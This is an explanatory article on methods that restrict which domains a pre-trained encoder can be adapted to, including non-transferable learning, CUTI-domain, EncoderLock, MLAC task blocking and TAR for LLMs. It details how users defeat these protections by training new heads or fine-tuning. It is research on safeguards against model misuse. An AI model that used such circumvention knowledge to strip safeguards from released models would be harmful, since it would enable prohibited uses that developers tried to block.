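# Restricting which domains a pre-trained encoder can be adapted to

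## Encoders, heads and what it means to authorise a use

Applicability authorization means changing a trained machine-learning model before its release so that it works well on some kinds of data and poorly on others. The models are mostly pre-trained encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers that other people use to build their own classifiers. A developer who publishes an encoder does not know what those classifiers will be for. One user may sort photographs of dogs by breed, and another may pick out tanks in drone footage. The developer can forbid the second use in a contract, and can also use applicability authorization to try to make the encoder itself work poorly for it.

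The idea comes partly from the protection of intellectual property. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares it with two older measures: watermarks and fingerprints, which let an owner trace a stolen model, and keys, without which a model will not run properly. Neither limits what a legitimate user does with the model. The research goes by several names. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) surveys a wide family of methods under the name non-transferable learning, *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the term task blocking, and another line of papers uses the word immunization.

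### From a photograph to a classifier

One example is DINOv3, an image encoder that Meta released in August 2025. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained its largest version, which has 7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a network), without human labels. The training set held 1.7 billion images, according to Meta's announcement of the release, also titled *DINOv3* (2025). The model turns a photograph into a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the photograph's embedding. Photographs with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, which makes the embeddings useful for tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

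Suppose a user wants to sort dogs into ten breeds. The user runs a few hundred labelled photographs through the encoder, collects the embeddings, and trains a small classifier, called the head, on them. The simplest head is linear. It computes a score for each breed as a weighted sum of the embedding's 4,096 numbers plus a constant, and picks the breed with the highest score. This head has 40,970 weights, compared with the encoder's 7 billion. Users also train bigger heads. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) uses a head of about 2.1 million weights on the same encoder to classify chest X-rays, which is about 0.03% of the encoder's size.

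Training a head while the encoder stays frozen is called probing, or linear probing if the head is linear. It takes little compute because the encoder needs to process each image only once. *CanViT* (2026) stored the embeddings and trained its linear heads on them, without running the encoder or loading the images again. To switch from dogs to ten types of military vehicle, the user needs new photographs, new labels and another 40,970 weights. The same encoder does most of the processing for both tasks.

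Fine-tuning changes the encoder's own weights as well as the head. It takes more computation, since every training step has to run through the whole network, and it can overwrite what the encoder had learnt before. With a good encoder, the gain may be small. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes DINOv3's predecessor, reports that fine-tuning brought only modest improvements over a linear head on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary user therefore often has little reason to fine-tune, but a user with a protected encoder has more, because fine-tuning may repair the features that the developer has damaged.

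### Three domains, and two kinds of prohibition

A domain here means a kind of data together with a task on it. Ding and colleagues divide domains into three groups. On an authorised domain the developer undertakes to keep performance; in the running example this is the sorting of dogs. On a prohibited domain, the military vehicles, the developer wants every head to do badly. All other domains are admissible: users may sort cats or delivery vans if they like, but the developer does not promise that it will go well. (Many papers say "source" for authorised and "target" for prohibited.)

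Much of the collateral damage happens in the admissible domains, which are easy to overlook. A delivery van shares wheels, windscreens and a boxy outline with an armoured carrier, so an encoder that can no longer recognise the carrier may also perform poorly on the van, even while its accuracy on dogs stays high. The problem is worse when the developer cannot say in advance what to prohibit. For this case, Hong and colleagues describe a "source-only" variant, in which the developer tries to degrade the model on everything except the authorised domain. This leaves no admissible domains, and the encoder loses most of the generality that made it worth publishing.

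A prohibition can apply to certain inputs or to certain questions about the same inputs. If pictures of dogs are authorised and pictures of tanks are prohibited, an encoder could in principle produce informative embeddings for the dogs and near-useless ones for the tanks, because the two can be told apart from the pictures. Henderson and colleagues prohibit a question instead. Given a set of professional biographies, a user may train a classifier for the person's profession but not for the person's gender. The encoder cannot tell from a biography which classifier the user intends to train, so it must give each biography a single embedding that is informative about profession and uninformative about gender. If most of the nurses in the data are women and most of the surgeons are men, an embedding that reveals profession also partly reveals gender. For some pairs of tasks, a loss of performance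 on the authorised task is provably unavoidable.

The dogs-and-tanks case also differs from what most researchers have tested. Nine of the eleven methods that Hong and colleagues tabulate assume that the authorised and prohibited domains share one set of labels, such as the digits 0 to 9 drawn in different visual styles. A user who moves from dog breeds to vehicles has a new set of labels, and so has to train a new head.

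### What the user can reach

Users can access an encoder in one of two ways. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and provide an interface through which users send photographs and receive embeddings. Ding and colleagues name Clarifai and OpenAI as companies that sell such a service. Users can train any head on the embeddings, but the encoder itself stays frozen. Alternatively, the developer can release the weights, which gives users the whole network on their own machines. They can then probe it, fine-tune it, or reset some layers to random values and retrain them.

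Resistance to probing is weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning, so we must judge each method by the access it assumes the user has. EncoderLock, proposed by Ding and colleagues, assumes a black-box setting in which the user knows neither the encoder's structure nor its weights, even if the encoder runs locally. This is reasonable when users reach the encoder through an interface, but much less so when the file is on their own disk. Henderson and colleagues assume the opposite, that model weights will eventually become generally available, and ask what protection could still work then.

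### The objective

Write $f_\phi$ for an encoder with weights $\phi$, so that $f_\phi(x)$ is the embedding of an input $x$, and $\theta$ for the weights of a head. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct labels a low probability. Let $L_A(\phi,\theta_A)$ be the loss on the authorised domain and $L_P(\phi,\theta_P)$ the loss on the prohibited one. Behind an interface, the developer's problem is roughly

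$$\min_{\phi}\;\Big[\;\min_{\theta_A} L_A(\phi,\theta_A)\;-\;\lambda\min_{\theta_P\in\mathcal{H}} L_P(\phi,\theta_P)\;\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of heads that a user might train. This is easiest to read from the inside. The developer settles on some weights $\phi$. The user then looks for the head in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest prohibited loss. The developer wants even this lowest loss to be high while the authorised loss stays low, and the number $\lambda$ fixes how much of one to give up for the other. By improving the prohibited head, the user pushes up the very quantity that the developer is trying to push down, which makes this a min-max problem. Ding and colleagues write their objective in min-max form too, with a cap on the number of weights that the developer may change.

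The inner search over heads is the most important part of this formula, because a user can always train a new head. Suppose that the developer leaves the search out and simply raises the loss of one existing head that tells tanks from lorries. An easy way is to swap the embeddings of the two, so that tanks land where lorries used to be. The old head now gets every picture wrong, but a new head trained on the swapped embeddings gets them right. More generally, if the protection only multiplies all the prohibited embeddings by an invertible matrix $Q$, a user can replace a linear head $W$ with $WQ^{-1}$ and get the same outputs as before. The developer has to remove the information that separates the classes, or leave it in a form that no head in $\mathcal{H}$ can use. The basic objective that Hong and colleagues give for non-transferable learning has no inner search. It is the authorised loss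 minus the weighted prohibited loss of a single network.

For released weights the user's options are wider. Let $a$ stand for a whole adaptation procedure, which takes the released encoder and the user's data and returns a finished classifier, possibly with quite different encoder weights. The prohibited term becomes

$$-\lambda\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} L_P\big(a(\phi)\big)$$

with $\mathcal{A}$ the set of procedures that the user can afford. Henderson and colleagues define the user's search in much this way. Probing is one member of $\mathcal{A}$ among many, so protection against all of $\mathcal{A}$ is at least as hard as protection against probing alone, and usually much harder.

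Every method has to deal with two design problems. The first is that domains share features. An encoder uses edges, textures, outlines and backgrounds to represent both dogs and tanks, so a change that reduces performance on the prohibited domain tends to reduce it on others too. This should get worse the more alike the domains are.

The other problem is that users choose their heads after release. The developer can train some heads during development and check that they fail, but cannot test all of $\mathcal{H}$. Each head tested gives only an upper bound on the loss of the best head, so one success proves that the protection is broken, but any number of failures leaves open that an untested head would succeed. This matters most with an adaptive user, who knows of the protection and chooses the head, data and training method to get around it.

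### Measuring success

The commonest measure is the relative accuracy drop, which Ding and colleagues define as

$$\frac{acc_{\text{before}}-acc_{\text{after}}}{acc_{\text{before}}}$$

where both accuracies come from heads trained on the encoder in question, before and after protection. They combine two domains in a Protection Performance Index (PPI), the factor by which prohibited accuracy falls divided by the factor by which accuracy falls on a domain that the developer wants to keep:

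$$\text{PPI}=\frac{acc^{P}_{\text{before}}\,/\,acc^{P}_{\text{after}}}{acc^{K}_{\text{before}}\,/\,acc^{K}_{\text{after}}}$$

Here $P$ is the prohibited domain and $K$ the domain to be kept, which may be authorised or admissible.

In an invented example, heads reach 80% on ten equally common types of military vehicle and 90% on dog breeds before protection, and 20% and 81% afterwards. The relative drop is 75% for the vehicles and 10% for the dogs, and the PPI is 4 divided by 1.11, or 3.6. A clumsier protection might take the vehicles down to 10% and the dogs down to 40%. Its PPI is 8 divided by 2.25, which also rounds to 3.6, although hardly anyone would want to use this encoder for dogs. A PPI reported without the underlying accuracies can therefore hide large differences between protected encoders.

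Neither number accounts for guessing, so accuracy should also be compared with chance. A head can always ignore the embedding and predict from how common each class is, and no protection can make the best head do worse than that. With ten equally common classes, the best head therefore has an accuracy of at least 10% and, in the objective above, a loss of at most $\ln 10$ (about 2.3). If there are two equally common vehicle types and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the relative drop is only 44%, yet nothing useful remains. If there are a hundred equally common types and accuracy falls from 60% to 12%, the relative drop is 80%, but the head is still right twelve times as often as a guesser. Accuracy far below chance is a bad sign, because a two-way head that is wrong 90% of the time becomes a good classifier once the user reverses its answers. Henderson and colleagues warn that a developer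 who simply maximises the harmful loss can end up with flipped labels of this sort.

A user with enough pictures of tanks can also skip the encoder and train a network from scratch, starting from random weights. The developer can't control how well that works. If training from scratch gives 45% on the invented vehicles, the user has no reason to use a protected encoder that gives 20%. If it gives only 15%, the encoder still helps, despite its 75% drop. Ding and colleagues suggest using the from-scratch accuracy as the threshold for calling an encoder secure, provided that the authorised domain loses no more than, say, 2%. Henderson and colleagues include the same comparison in their definition of success. Given the same examples and the same tuning budget, the blocked model should do no better on the harmful task than a randomly initialised one. They add that even a random network may learn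 the task when data are plentiful, in which case the comparison should be of how much computation each network needs to reach a given accuracy.

The comparison is fair only if both sides get the same data and effort. It also does not cover rival encoders. A user who is blocked from using one model may download another that is just as good, which limits what any single developer can achieve.

### What developers do now

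Without methods of this kind, developers mostly rely on terms of use. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) covers the running example. It forbids end uses that trade controls prohibit, including those "related to military or warfare purposes", but lets users modify the model freely for other ends. If a user breaches the agreement, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then delete the model. Meta can act only if it learns of the breach, and it can't see how an encoder is used on a private machine. As Henderson and colleagues point out, a licence also needs someone with the means to enforce it, and the offender may live in a country where nobody will do so.

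Gated access adds a check before the download. According to kerasformers' *dinov3 vitl16*, a page for a version of the encoder in the Keras software library, Meta's original DINOv3 weights are gated under the licence. A gate can keep out people who will not identify themselves or sign, but one leak is enough to get around it. Henderson and colleagues recount that Meta released its language model Llama only by agreement, and the weights soon turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer that offers only an interface can avoid leaks by users and cut off an abuser at any time. But it has to pay for the servers and monitor the traffic, which Henderson and colleagues note many research groups cannot afford to do.

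Some developers instead leave data out of pre-training, so that the model never learns the unwanted domain well. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers deliberately excluded one category of data, which made the model weaker on that category. The developer has to make this choice before an expensive training run and cannot easily revise it afterwards. Excluding data also works less directly for an encoder. An image encoder trained without pictures of tanks still has features for metal, wheels and outlines, and the user who trains the head supplies the pictures of tanks.

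## Non-transferable learning and why a new head often undoes it

An encoder trained without pictures of tanks can still help recognize them, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to train the restriction into the network. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early method for this, called NTL, and introduced the term "applicability authorization" for what it does. NTL limits the data on which a model works, rather than limiting who can run it as a key would. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a recommendation system on adults and wants it not to work for teenagers. The user in this setting feeds inputs from the wrong domain to a finished classifier, including its head, and does not train anything.

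### The loss

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains an encoder and a head together on labelled examples from two domains that share one set of labels, such as handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. It lowers the loss on the authorised domain and raises it on the prohibited one. Wang and colleagues added a term that pushes the two domains' embeddings apart, because they saw that training without it might change only the head and leave the embeddings much as they were. In that case, a user with a few labelled prohibited examples could easily restore performance by adapting the head.

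Their measure of the distance between domains is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of embeddings within each domain with the similarity across domains. The similarity of two embeddings is $e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}$, which equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With $z,z'$ drawn from the authorised embeddings and $w,w'$ from the prohibited ones,

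$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}+\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\|w-w'\|^2}-2\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\|z-w\|^2}$$

If both domains have the same distribution of embeddings, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. If each domain shrinks to a single point and the two points lie far apart, the first two terms are 1, the last is 0, and the MMD reaches its maximum of 2. (In their code Wang and colleagues use five such similarity functions of different widths, so that both short and long distances count.)

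In the notation of the previous section, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{NTL}}=L_A-\min\big(\beta,\;\alpha\,L_P\,D\big),\qquad D=\min\big(\beta',\;\alpha'\,\text{MMD}\big)$$

with $\alpha=\alpha'=0.1$ and $\beta=\beta'=1$. Here $L_P$ is the prohibited loss of the same head that serves the authorised domain, so there is no inner search over heads.

Because the loss multiplies $L_P$ by $D$, the network has to both misclassify the prohibited digits and separate the two domains' embeddings to benefit from the product. $L_P$ has no upper limit, so without the caps the network could keep lowering its total loss by making its prohibited predictions ever more wrong, at the expense of the authorised domain. Once the product reaches $\beta$, increasing it further doesn't lower the total loss. The exact scaling seems to matter little. With MNIST (plain handwritten digits) authorised and USPS (digits scanned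 from envelopes) prohibited, accuracy on USPS stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% as Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5.

### Results with the original head

The main experiments use five datasets of digit images: MNIST, USPS, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on varied backgrounds) and SYN-D (synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds). Wang and colleagues took VGG-11, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it on 8,000 images per domain. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

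Accuracy on the prohibited digits fell to around 10% in nearly every pair, which is what guessing gives. The biggest fall was on MNIST with MNIST-M authorised, from 97.0% with ordinary training to 11.7% with NTL. Accuracy on MNIST-M fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits with backgrounds added, so the network had learnt to fail on much the same digits without the backgrounds. Across all pairs, the average relative drop was about 80% on prohibited domains and between 1.0% and 2.3% on authorised ones.

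### Prohibiting everything else

NTL as described so far needs examples of the prohibited domain. For developers who have none, Wang and colleagues offer a source-only version that generates substitutes. They train a generator, a network that turns random noise and a chosen digit into an image, against a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones and to identify the digit. Once the generator imitates the authorised domain well, they freeze the second network and retrain the generator to move its images away from the authorised ones, again measured by MMD. An extra loss term keeps the digit recognisable. They do this for five distances, with the MMD limited to between 0.1 and 0.5. Because the generator might otherwise move the images in the same direction every time, they repeat the process with more and more of its layers frozen, which gives four directions for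 each distance. The generated images then serve as the prohibited domain.

Training on generated images worked almost as well as training on images from the real prohibited domain. With MNIST-M authorised, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.0% to 14.7%, although the developer had used no MNIST images as a prohibited domain. The result was weakest with SYN-D authorised, where accuracy on MNIST fell only from 60.4% to 39.2%, compared with 10.7% when NTL trained on MNIST directly. The generated images probably did not resemble plain digits closely enough.

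Wang and colleagues also combined the source-only version with a patch that marks authorised inputs. The patch is a faint pattern that adds a fixed amount (20 on a scale of 0 to 255 for simple digits) to the red value of every pixel in an even row or an even column, which is three pixels in four. Authorised images with the patch form the authorised domain. The same images without it, and generated images with or without it, form the prohibited domain. A network trained this way on MNIST correctly classified 98.5% of patched MNIST images and an average of 13.0% of other images. The highest accuracy that any of the digit networks reached on an unauthorised digit set was 42.7%, when the MNIST-M network was tested on patched MNIST images.

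The patch works like a key, but anyone who learns the pattern can add it to their own images. Wang and colleagues leave forgery to later work. They also use the patch as a watermark by making the patched images the prohibited domain instead. An owner can then identify a stolen copy because it fails on those images.

### Style and content: CUTI-domain

*Model Barrier* (2023) keeps the basic plan but replaces the MMD term with an artificial third domain between the authorised and prohibited ones, called CUTI-domain (for compact un-transferable isolation domain). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Say No to Freeloader*, explain the idea and extend it into CUPI-domain. They treat an image's features as a mixture of content, such as the shape of a digit, and style, such as texture, brightness and background. The mean and variance of the features represent the style. To build the isolation domain,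 they replace the style in the features of prohibited images with the style of authorised ones. Training then lowers the loss on the authorised domain and raises it on the other two. Because the isolation domain resembles the authorised one in style, the network has to learn a tighter boundary around what it may recognise. CUPI-domain adds stored averages for each class and further loss terms.

With the original heads, CUPI-domain and CUTI-domain both beat NTL. On four digit sets, *Say No to Freeloader* reports an average relative drop on prohibited domains of 86.9% for CUPI-domain, 84.9% for CUTI-domain and 76.3% for NTL. The drops on authorised domains were 0.02%, 0.13% and 1.39% respectively. The paper also argues that NTL's distance term hurts recognition in the authorised domain because it ignores classes. *Model Barrier* finds that CUTI-domain also beats NTL when the developer has no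 prohibited data and trains on generated images.

### New heads on the same encoders

None of these results involves a user who trains a head on prohibited data. Wang and colleagues came closest when they tested whether a thief could remove the watermark. They replaced the head of a protected network with a randomly initialised one and fine-tuned the whole network on 30% of the training set. Accuracy on patched images stayed between 9.1% and 15.7%. But Hong and colleagues class this as an attack with authorised data, because the thief retrains on images that the network already handles and hopes that accuracy on the others will improve too. A user who wants to classify prohibited images would train on those images instead.

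Ding and colleagues ran that test as part of their work on EncoderLock. They took networks protected by NTL and by CUTI-domain, froze the convolutional layers as the encoder, and trained new heads on 10% of the data from the domain in question. With MNIST-M authorised and USPS prohibited, a new head on an unprotected encoder reached 94.7% on USPS. It still reached 77.3% under NTL and 90.6% under CUTI-domain, compared with 17.8% under EncoderLock. Meanwhile accuracy on the authorised MNIST-M fell from 94.2% to 81.6% under NTL and to 66.6% under CUTI-domain. The PPI for NTL is therefore

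$$\frac{94.7/77.3}{94.2/81.6}=\frac{1.23}{1.15}\approx 1.06$$

and for CUTI-domain it is 1.05 divided by 1.41, or about 0.74. A value of 1 means that both domains suffered in the same proportion. NTL barely favoured the authorised domain, and CUTI-domain damaged it more than the prohibited one.

The table below covers all nine pairs in the retest. The original-head column gives the accuracies Wang and colleagues reported under NTL, and the next three columns give those Ding and colleagues measured with new heads. All four columns show percentage accuracy on the prohibited domain. The PPI for NTL is calculated from Ding and colleagues' figures for both domains.

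| Authorised → prohibited | Original head, NTL | New head, unprotected | New head, NTL | New head, CUTI-domain | PPI for NTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST-M | 9.8 | 65.2 | 12.8 | 33.7 | 4.69 |
| USPS → SYN-D | 8.8 | 87.1 | 28.2 | 77.7 | 2.81 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 9.8 | 68.2 | 33.7 | 56.1 | 1.99 |
| MNIST → USPS | 14.5 | 96.4 | 78.1 | 93.6 | 1.21 |
| SYN-D → MNIST-M | 12.5 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 1.15 |
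| MNIST-M → USPS | 13.7 | 94.7 | 77.3 | 90.6 | 1.06 |
| SYN-D → MNIST | 10.7 | 97.1 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 1.03 |
| SVHN → USPS | 14.2 | 92.7 | 88.4 | 91.3 | 0.87 |
| SVHN → MNIST-M | 10.2 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 61.5 | 0.82 |

All nine pairs look like successes with the original head, but a new head recovers most of the lost accuracy in six of them. With SVHN authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, the new head did slightly better on the protected encoder than on the unprotected one. CUTI-domain beat NTL on average with the original heads, but in eight of the nine pairs a new head reached higher accuracy on the prohibited domain with CUTI-domain than with NTL.

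In some cases, NTL still substantially reduced accuracy on the prohibited domain after a new head was trained. With USPS authorised, a new head got only 12.8% on MNIST-M, close to guessing, and 28.2% on SYN-D. With MNIST authorised, accuracy on MNIST-M roughly halved. In all three cases the authorised digits are plain and grey, while the prohibited ones have coloured backgrounds. A plausible reason is that a network for plain digits can lose the ability to handle backgrounds and still do nearly as well on its authorised task. A network that has to read digits against backgrounds needs features that also work on plain digits.

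Even here, the prohibition was barely selective. With USPS authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, accuracy on SVHN, which was not prohibited, fell from 58.2% to 19.3%. If we take SVHN as the domain to be kept, the PPI drops from 4.69 to 1.69. When Ding and colleagues prohibited SYN-D instead, accuracy still fell to 17.1% on MNIST-M and 18.7% on SVHN. So the choice of authorised domain seems to have mattered much more than the choice of prohibited domain, and the seemingly targeted restriction may be mostly general damage to the encoder.

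The retest should be read with caution, because Ding and colleagues were proposing a rival method and had less reason to tune NTL and CUTI-domain carefully than their inventors did. Their authorised accuracies are well below the published ones. NTL reached 81.6% on MNIST-M, where Wang and colleagues reported 89.2%, and CUTI-domain reached 66.6%, where *Say No to Freeloader* reports no loss. The small training sets for the new heads may explain part of the gap, and different training settings may explain more, so these figures should not be taken as the best either method can do on the authorised domain. The high prohibited accuracies are harder to dismiss, because a new head could not reach them unless the encoder still contained the information. At most, better training might have left less of it in the encoder.

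The test also goes beyond what NTL was designed to do. Ding and colleagues note that the earlier work assumed a user who runs the model without fine-tuning it. NTL works as Wang and colleagues claimed under that assumption.

How much of the old head the user replaces may also matter. When Hong and colleagues retrained only a re-initialised last layer on labelled prohibited photographs, accuracy stayed at 9.6% under NTL and 9.7% under CUTI-domain. The heads that Wang and colleagues trained have three layers. If much of the damage is in the earlier layers of the head, replacing the whole head would remove it but replacing only the last layer would not. The datasets also differed, so this is only a possible explanation. Developers who publish an encoder normally leave out the head, so their users are in the same position as Ding and colleagues.

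### Separate domains, separable classes

Ding and colleagues explain the failure with a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings for MNIST-M and USPS. NTL separates the two domains, but images of the same digit still cluster together within the prohibited domain. The clusters are even clearer under CUTI-domain. With either method, a new head therefore only has to learn which digit each cluster represents.

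A small invented example shows why the loss allows this. Suppose embeddings are single numbers. All authorised images land at 0, prohibited images of a 3 land at 10, and equally common prohibited images of an 8 land at 10.1. The similarity across domains is almost zero. Within the prohibited domain, half of all pairs show the same digit and have similarity 1, and the other half have similarity $e^{-0.01}\approx 0.99$, so the average is 0.995. The MMD is 1.995, against a maximum of 2. If the old head classifies every embedding above 5 as a 7, the prohibited loss is high as well, and both factors of the NTL term are large. Yet a new head with a threshold at 10.05 classifies every prohibited image correctly. Merging the two digits would raise the MMD by only 0.005, so it would barely improve the loss.

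Identifying which of two equally common domains an image comes from takes one bit, and identifying which of ten equally common digits it shows takes about 3.3 bits. An embedding has ample room for both. The distance term rewards the network for encoding the domain, which does not require it to discard information about the digit.

Wang and colleagues do offer a theorem that seems to close the gap. It states that as the head's loss on a domain rises, the information that the embeddings $z$ carry about the labels $y$ must fall. The proof assumes that everything $z$ reveals about $y$ passes through the head's prediction $\hat y$, so that

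$$I(z;y)\le I(\hat y;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. This is true only if the current head already extracts everything that the embedding has to offer. In general the inequality runs the other way. The head computes $\hat y$ from $z$, so $\hat y$ cannot reveal more about the label than $z$ does, and $I(\hat y;y)\le I(z;y)$. A head that fails therefore sets no upper limit on what a different head can extract from the same embeddings.

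## Blocking one task in a text encoder: self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues designed their protection against a user who trains on prohibited data and can change the encoder as well as the head. They presented it at a workshop in 2022 as an early proposal for models whose weights are public. Task blocking aims to make the released model so hard to adapt to the prohibited task that the user would do as well to start from random weights, though the task can still be learned.

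The cost can be in labelled examples or in computation. For a user with a set $D_n$ of $n$ examples, the advantage of starting from the released encoder $\phi$ instead of random weights $\phi_r$ is

$$E_n=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}M\big(a(\phi,D_n)\big)-\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}M\big(a(\phi_r,D_n)\big)$$

where $M$ is a score such as accuracy and $\mathcal{A}$ is again the set of procedures that the user can afford. Blocking succeeds if $E_n$, averaged over different values of $n$, is zero or less. In their experiment, Henderson and colleagues measure only the cost in examples.

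### Training against a simulated user

NTL raises the prohibited loss of one existing head. Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), the method that Henderson and colleagues propose, raises the loss that a user would have after training. The developer therefore plays the user over and over, which requires knowing the prohibited task in advance and having labelled examples of it. Each training step goes as follows:

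1. Copy the current encoder, attach a head for the prohibited task, and pick a fine-tuning method from a prepared set.
2. Train the copy and its head for $K$ steps on prohibited examples. This is the inner loop.
3. After each of these steps, measure the prohibited loss on a separate batch. Average the $K$ losses.
4. Measure the authorised loss of the original encoder, which the inner loop has not touched.
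5. Change the original encoder so that the authorised loss falls and the averaged prohibited loss rises. This is the outer loop.
6. Change the simulated user's starting head and learning rate (the size of each training step) so that the averaged prohibited loss falls. Update the authorised head too, and discard the copy.

The last step keeps the simulated user strong, because each inner loop starts with a head and a learning rate that have worked well so far. In the notation used earlier, with $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the objective is

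$$\min_{\phi,\theta_A}\;\max_{\theta_P,\alpha}\;\Big[\,L_A(\phi,\theta_A)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_P(\phi_k,\theta_k)\Big]$$

Here $\phi_k$ and $\theta_k$ are the encoder and the prohibited head after $k$ steps of the inner loop, starting from $\phi_0=\phi$ and $\theta_0=\theta_P$. With plain gradient descent, each step is

$$(\phi_k,\theta_k)=(\phi_{k-1},\theta_{k-1})-\alpha\,\nabla L_P(\phi_{k-1},\theta_{k-1})$$

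The simulated user maximizes the bracket to lower $L_P$. If we set $K=0$, the encoder trains only against the current head, with no adaptation. This is adversarial censoring, which Edwards and Storkey published in 2015.

To guard against flipped labels, Henderson and colleagues calibrate the simulated user's head before they measure each loss. They fit the linear adjustment of its two output scores that gives the lowest loss on the batch, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. Negative coefficients correct flipped labels. Setting all coefficients to zero gives each class a probability of one half and a loss of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), so the calibrated loss cannot exceed that. The developer therefore gains no more by making the user confidently wrong than by reducing the user to guessing.

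### Differentiating through the inner loop

To improve the encoder, the developer needs to know how a small change in the released weights would alter the user's loss at the end of the inner loop. The change moves the user's starting point, and it also alters every gradient that the user then follows. For a single step, leaving the head aside, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi\,L_P(\phi_1)=\big(I-\alpha H\big)\,\nabla L_P\big|_{\phi_1}$$

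where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_P$ at $\phi$, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. With $K$ steps there are $K$ such factors, one for each step.

An invented example with one weight shows why these factors matter. Suppose the prohibited loss is shaped like a bowl, and each of the user's training steps halves the distance to the bottom. If the developer moves the released weight by 1, the user's weight differs by 1/2 after one step and by only 1/65,536 after sixteen, so starting the user higher up the side of the bowl is nearly useless. The developer has to find weights from which training goes badly, such as a flat region where the gradients are tiny. The second derivatives help to find them.

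This takes a lot of memory and computation. The computer has to keep a record of the whole inner loop in memory and then work backwards through it, multiplying by $H$ at each step. The software computes these products without writing out $H$. Henderson and colleagues run 50,000 outer steps, so an inner loop of 16 steps means 800,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. They chose a very small encoder to reduce the memory and computation needed.

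In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) drop the second derivatives for a language model with 8 billion weights. They treat the total distance that the user's training moves the weights as fixed, so the expression above reduces to the gradient at the adapted weights. In the bowl example, this would mean assuming that the shift of 1 survives all sixteen steps. Even with this shortcut, they could not keep a record for every inner step in memory at once, so they compute the gradients one at a time and add them up.

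### Professions and gender in online biographies

The texts are 397,340 English biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues extracted from a public crawl of the web for *Bias in Bios* (2019). Each has one of 28 occupation labels. The most common is professor, with 118,400 biographies, and the least common is rapper, with 1,406. The researchers inferred each subject's gender, recorded as binary, from the pronouns.

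Henderson and colleagues made identifying profession the authorised task and identifying gender the prohibited one. A randomly initialised network learnt to identify gender from the original texts with over 90% accuracy after seeing 10 examples, which left little room for pre-training to help. The researchers therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their".

Profession and gender prediction are hard to separate because both labels come from the same text and many words besides pronouns indicate gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles, and balanced the data so that men and women were equally common in every occupation. Two classifiers still identified gender with 65.5% and 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest clues, and deleting every word that correlates with gender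 would not have been feasible. Their occupation classifier also gave more weight to the word "women" after the explicit gender indicators were deleted, so training on profession may lead an encoder to keep some of these clues.

Profession also helps predict gender. Only 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test set are women, so a user who can recognise surgeons and always guesses "man" for them is right about 85% of the time.

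The encoder was BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. After protecting it, Henderson and colleagues gave the user 20, 50, 100 or 200 biographies with gender labels. For each set, they ran 50 fine-tuning trials with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps (up to 1,000) and choices of layers to freeze. They kept the trial that did best on the entire evaluation set. This favours the user, since someone with only 20 labelled examples would not have such a set for choosing the best trial. They repeated the search six times with different samples and random seeds.

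The comparisons were a randomly initialised network, the ordinary BERT-tiny, BERT-tiny fine-tuned on professions, and BERT-tiny with adversarial censoring. Henderson and colleagues plot the gender accuracies as curves, on a scale from 55% to 80%. Their findings were:

- With MLAC, the user did almost exactly as well as with the random network at all four sample sizes.
- Adversarial censoring had no apparent effect once the user had fine-tuned the encoder.
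- Of the inner loops they tried (0, 4 and 16 steps), the 16-step one brought the user close to the random network.
- Calibration improved blocking modestly on average.
- On professions, the blocked encoder beat ordinary BERT-tiny adapted from a few examples.

The comparison of inner loops is the most informative because only the inner loop changes. Training against only the current head left the prohibited information available to a user who fine-tunes, much as NTL left it available to a new head. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to hold back a user who could take up to 1,000.

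The result on professions is weaker evidence. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that MLAC's lead over an encoder adapted from a few examples is expected, because MLAC trains directly on professions with the full training set. They measured no other permitted task, so an encoder that had lost the ability to do anything except predict professions could pass both of their tests, although nobody would want it as a general text encoder. They leave open whether users could still fine-tune a blocked model for other desired tasks, and whether blocking carries over to biographies from another source. The plotted accuracies also span only about 25 percentage points, so blocking could remove only a fairly small advantage here.

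### Larger models and a different loss

Later methods also use two loops. SOPHON applies a similar scheme to image classifiers and generators. Tamirisa and colleagues apply their method, TAR, to the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with inner loops of 64 steps. They first train the model to do badly on a dangerous subject, then use the two loops to make that change hard to reverse.

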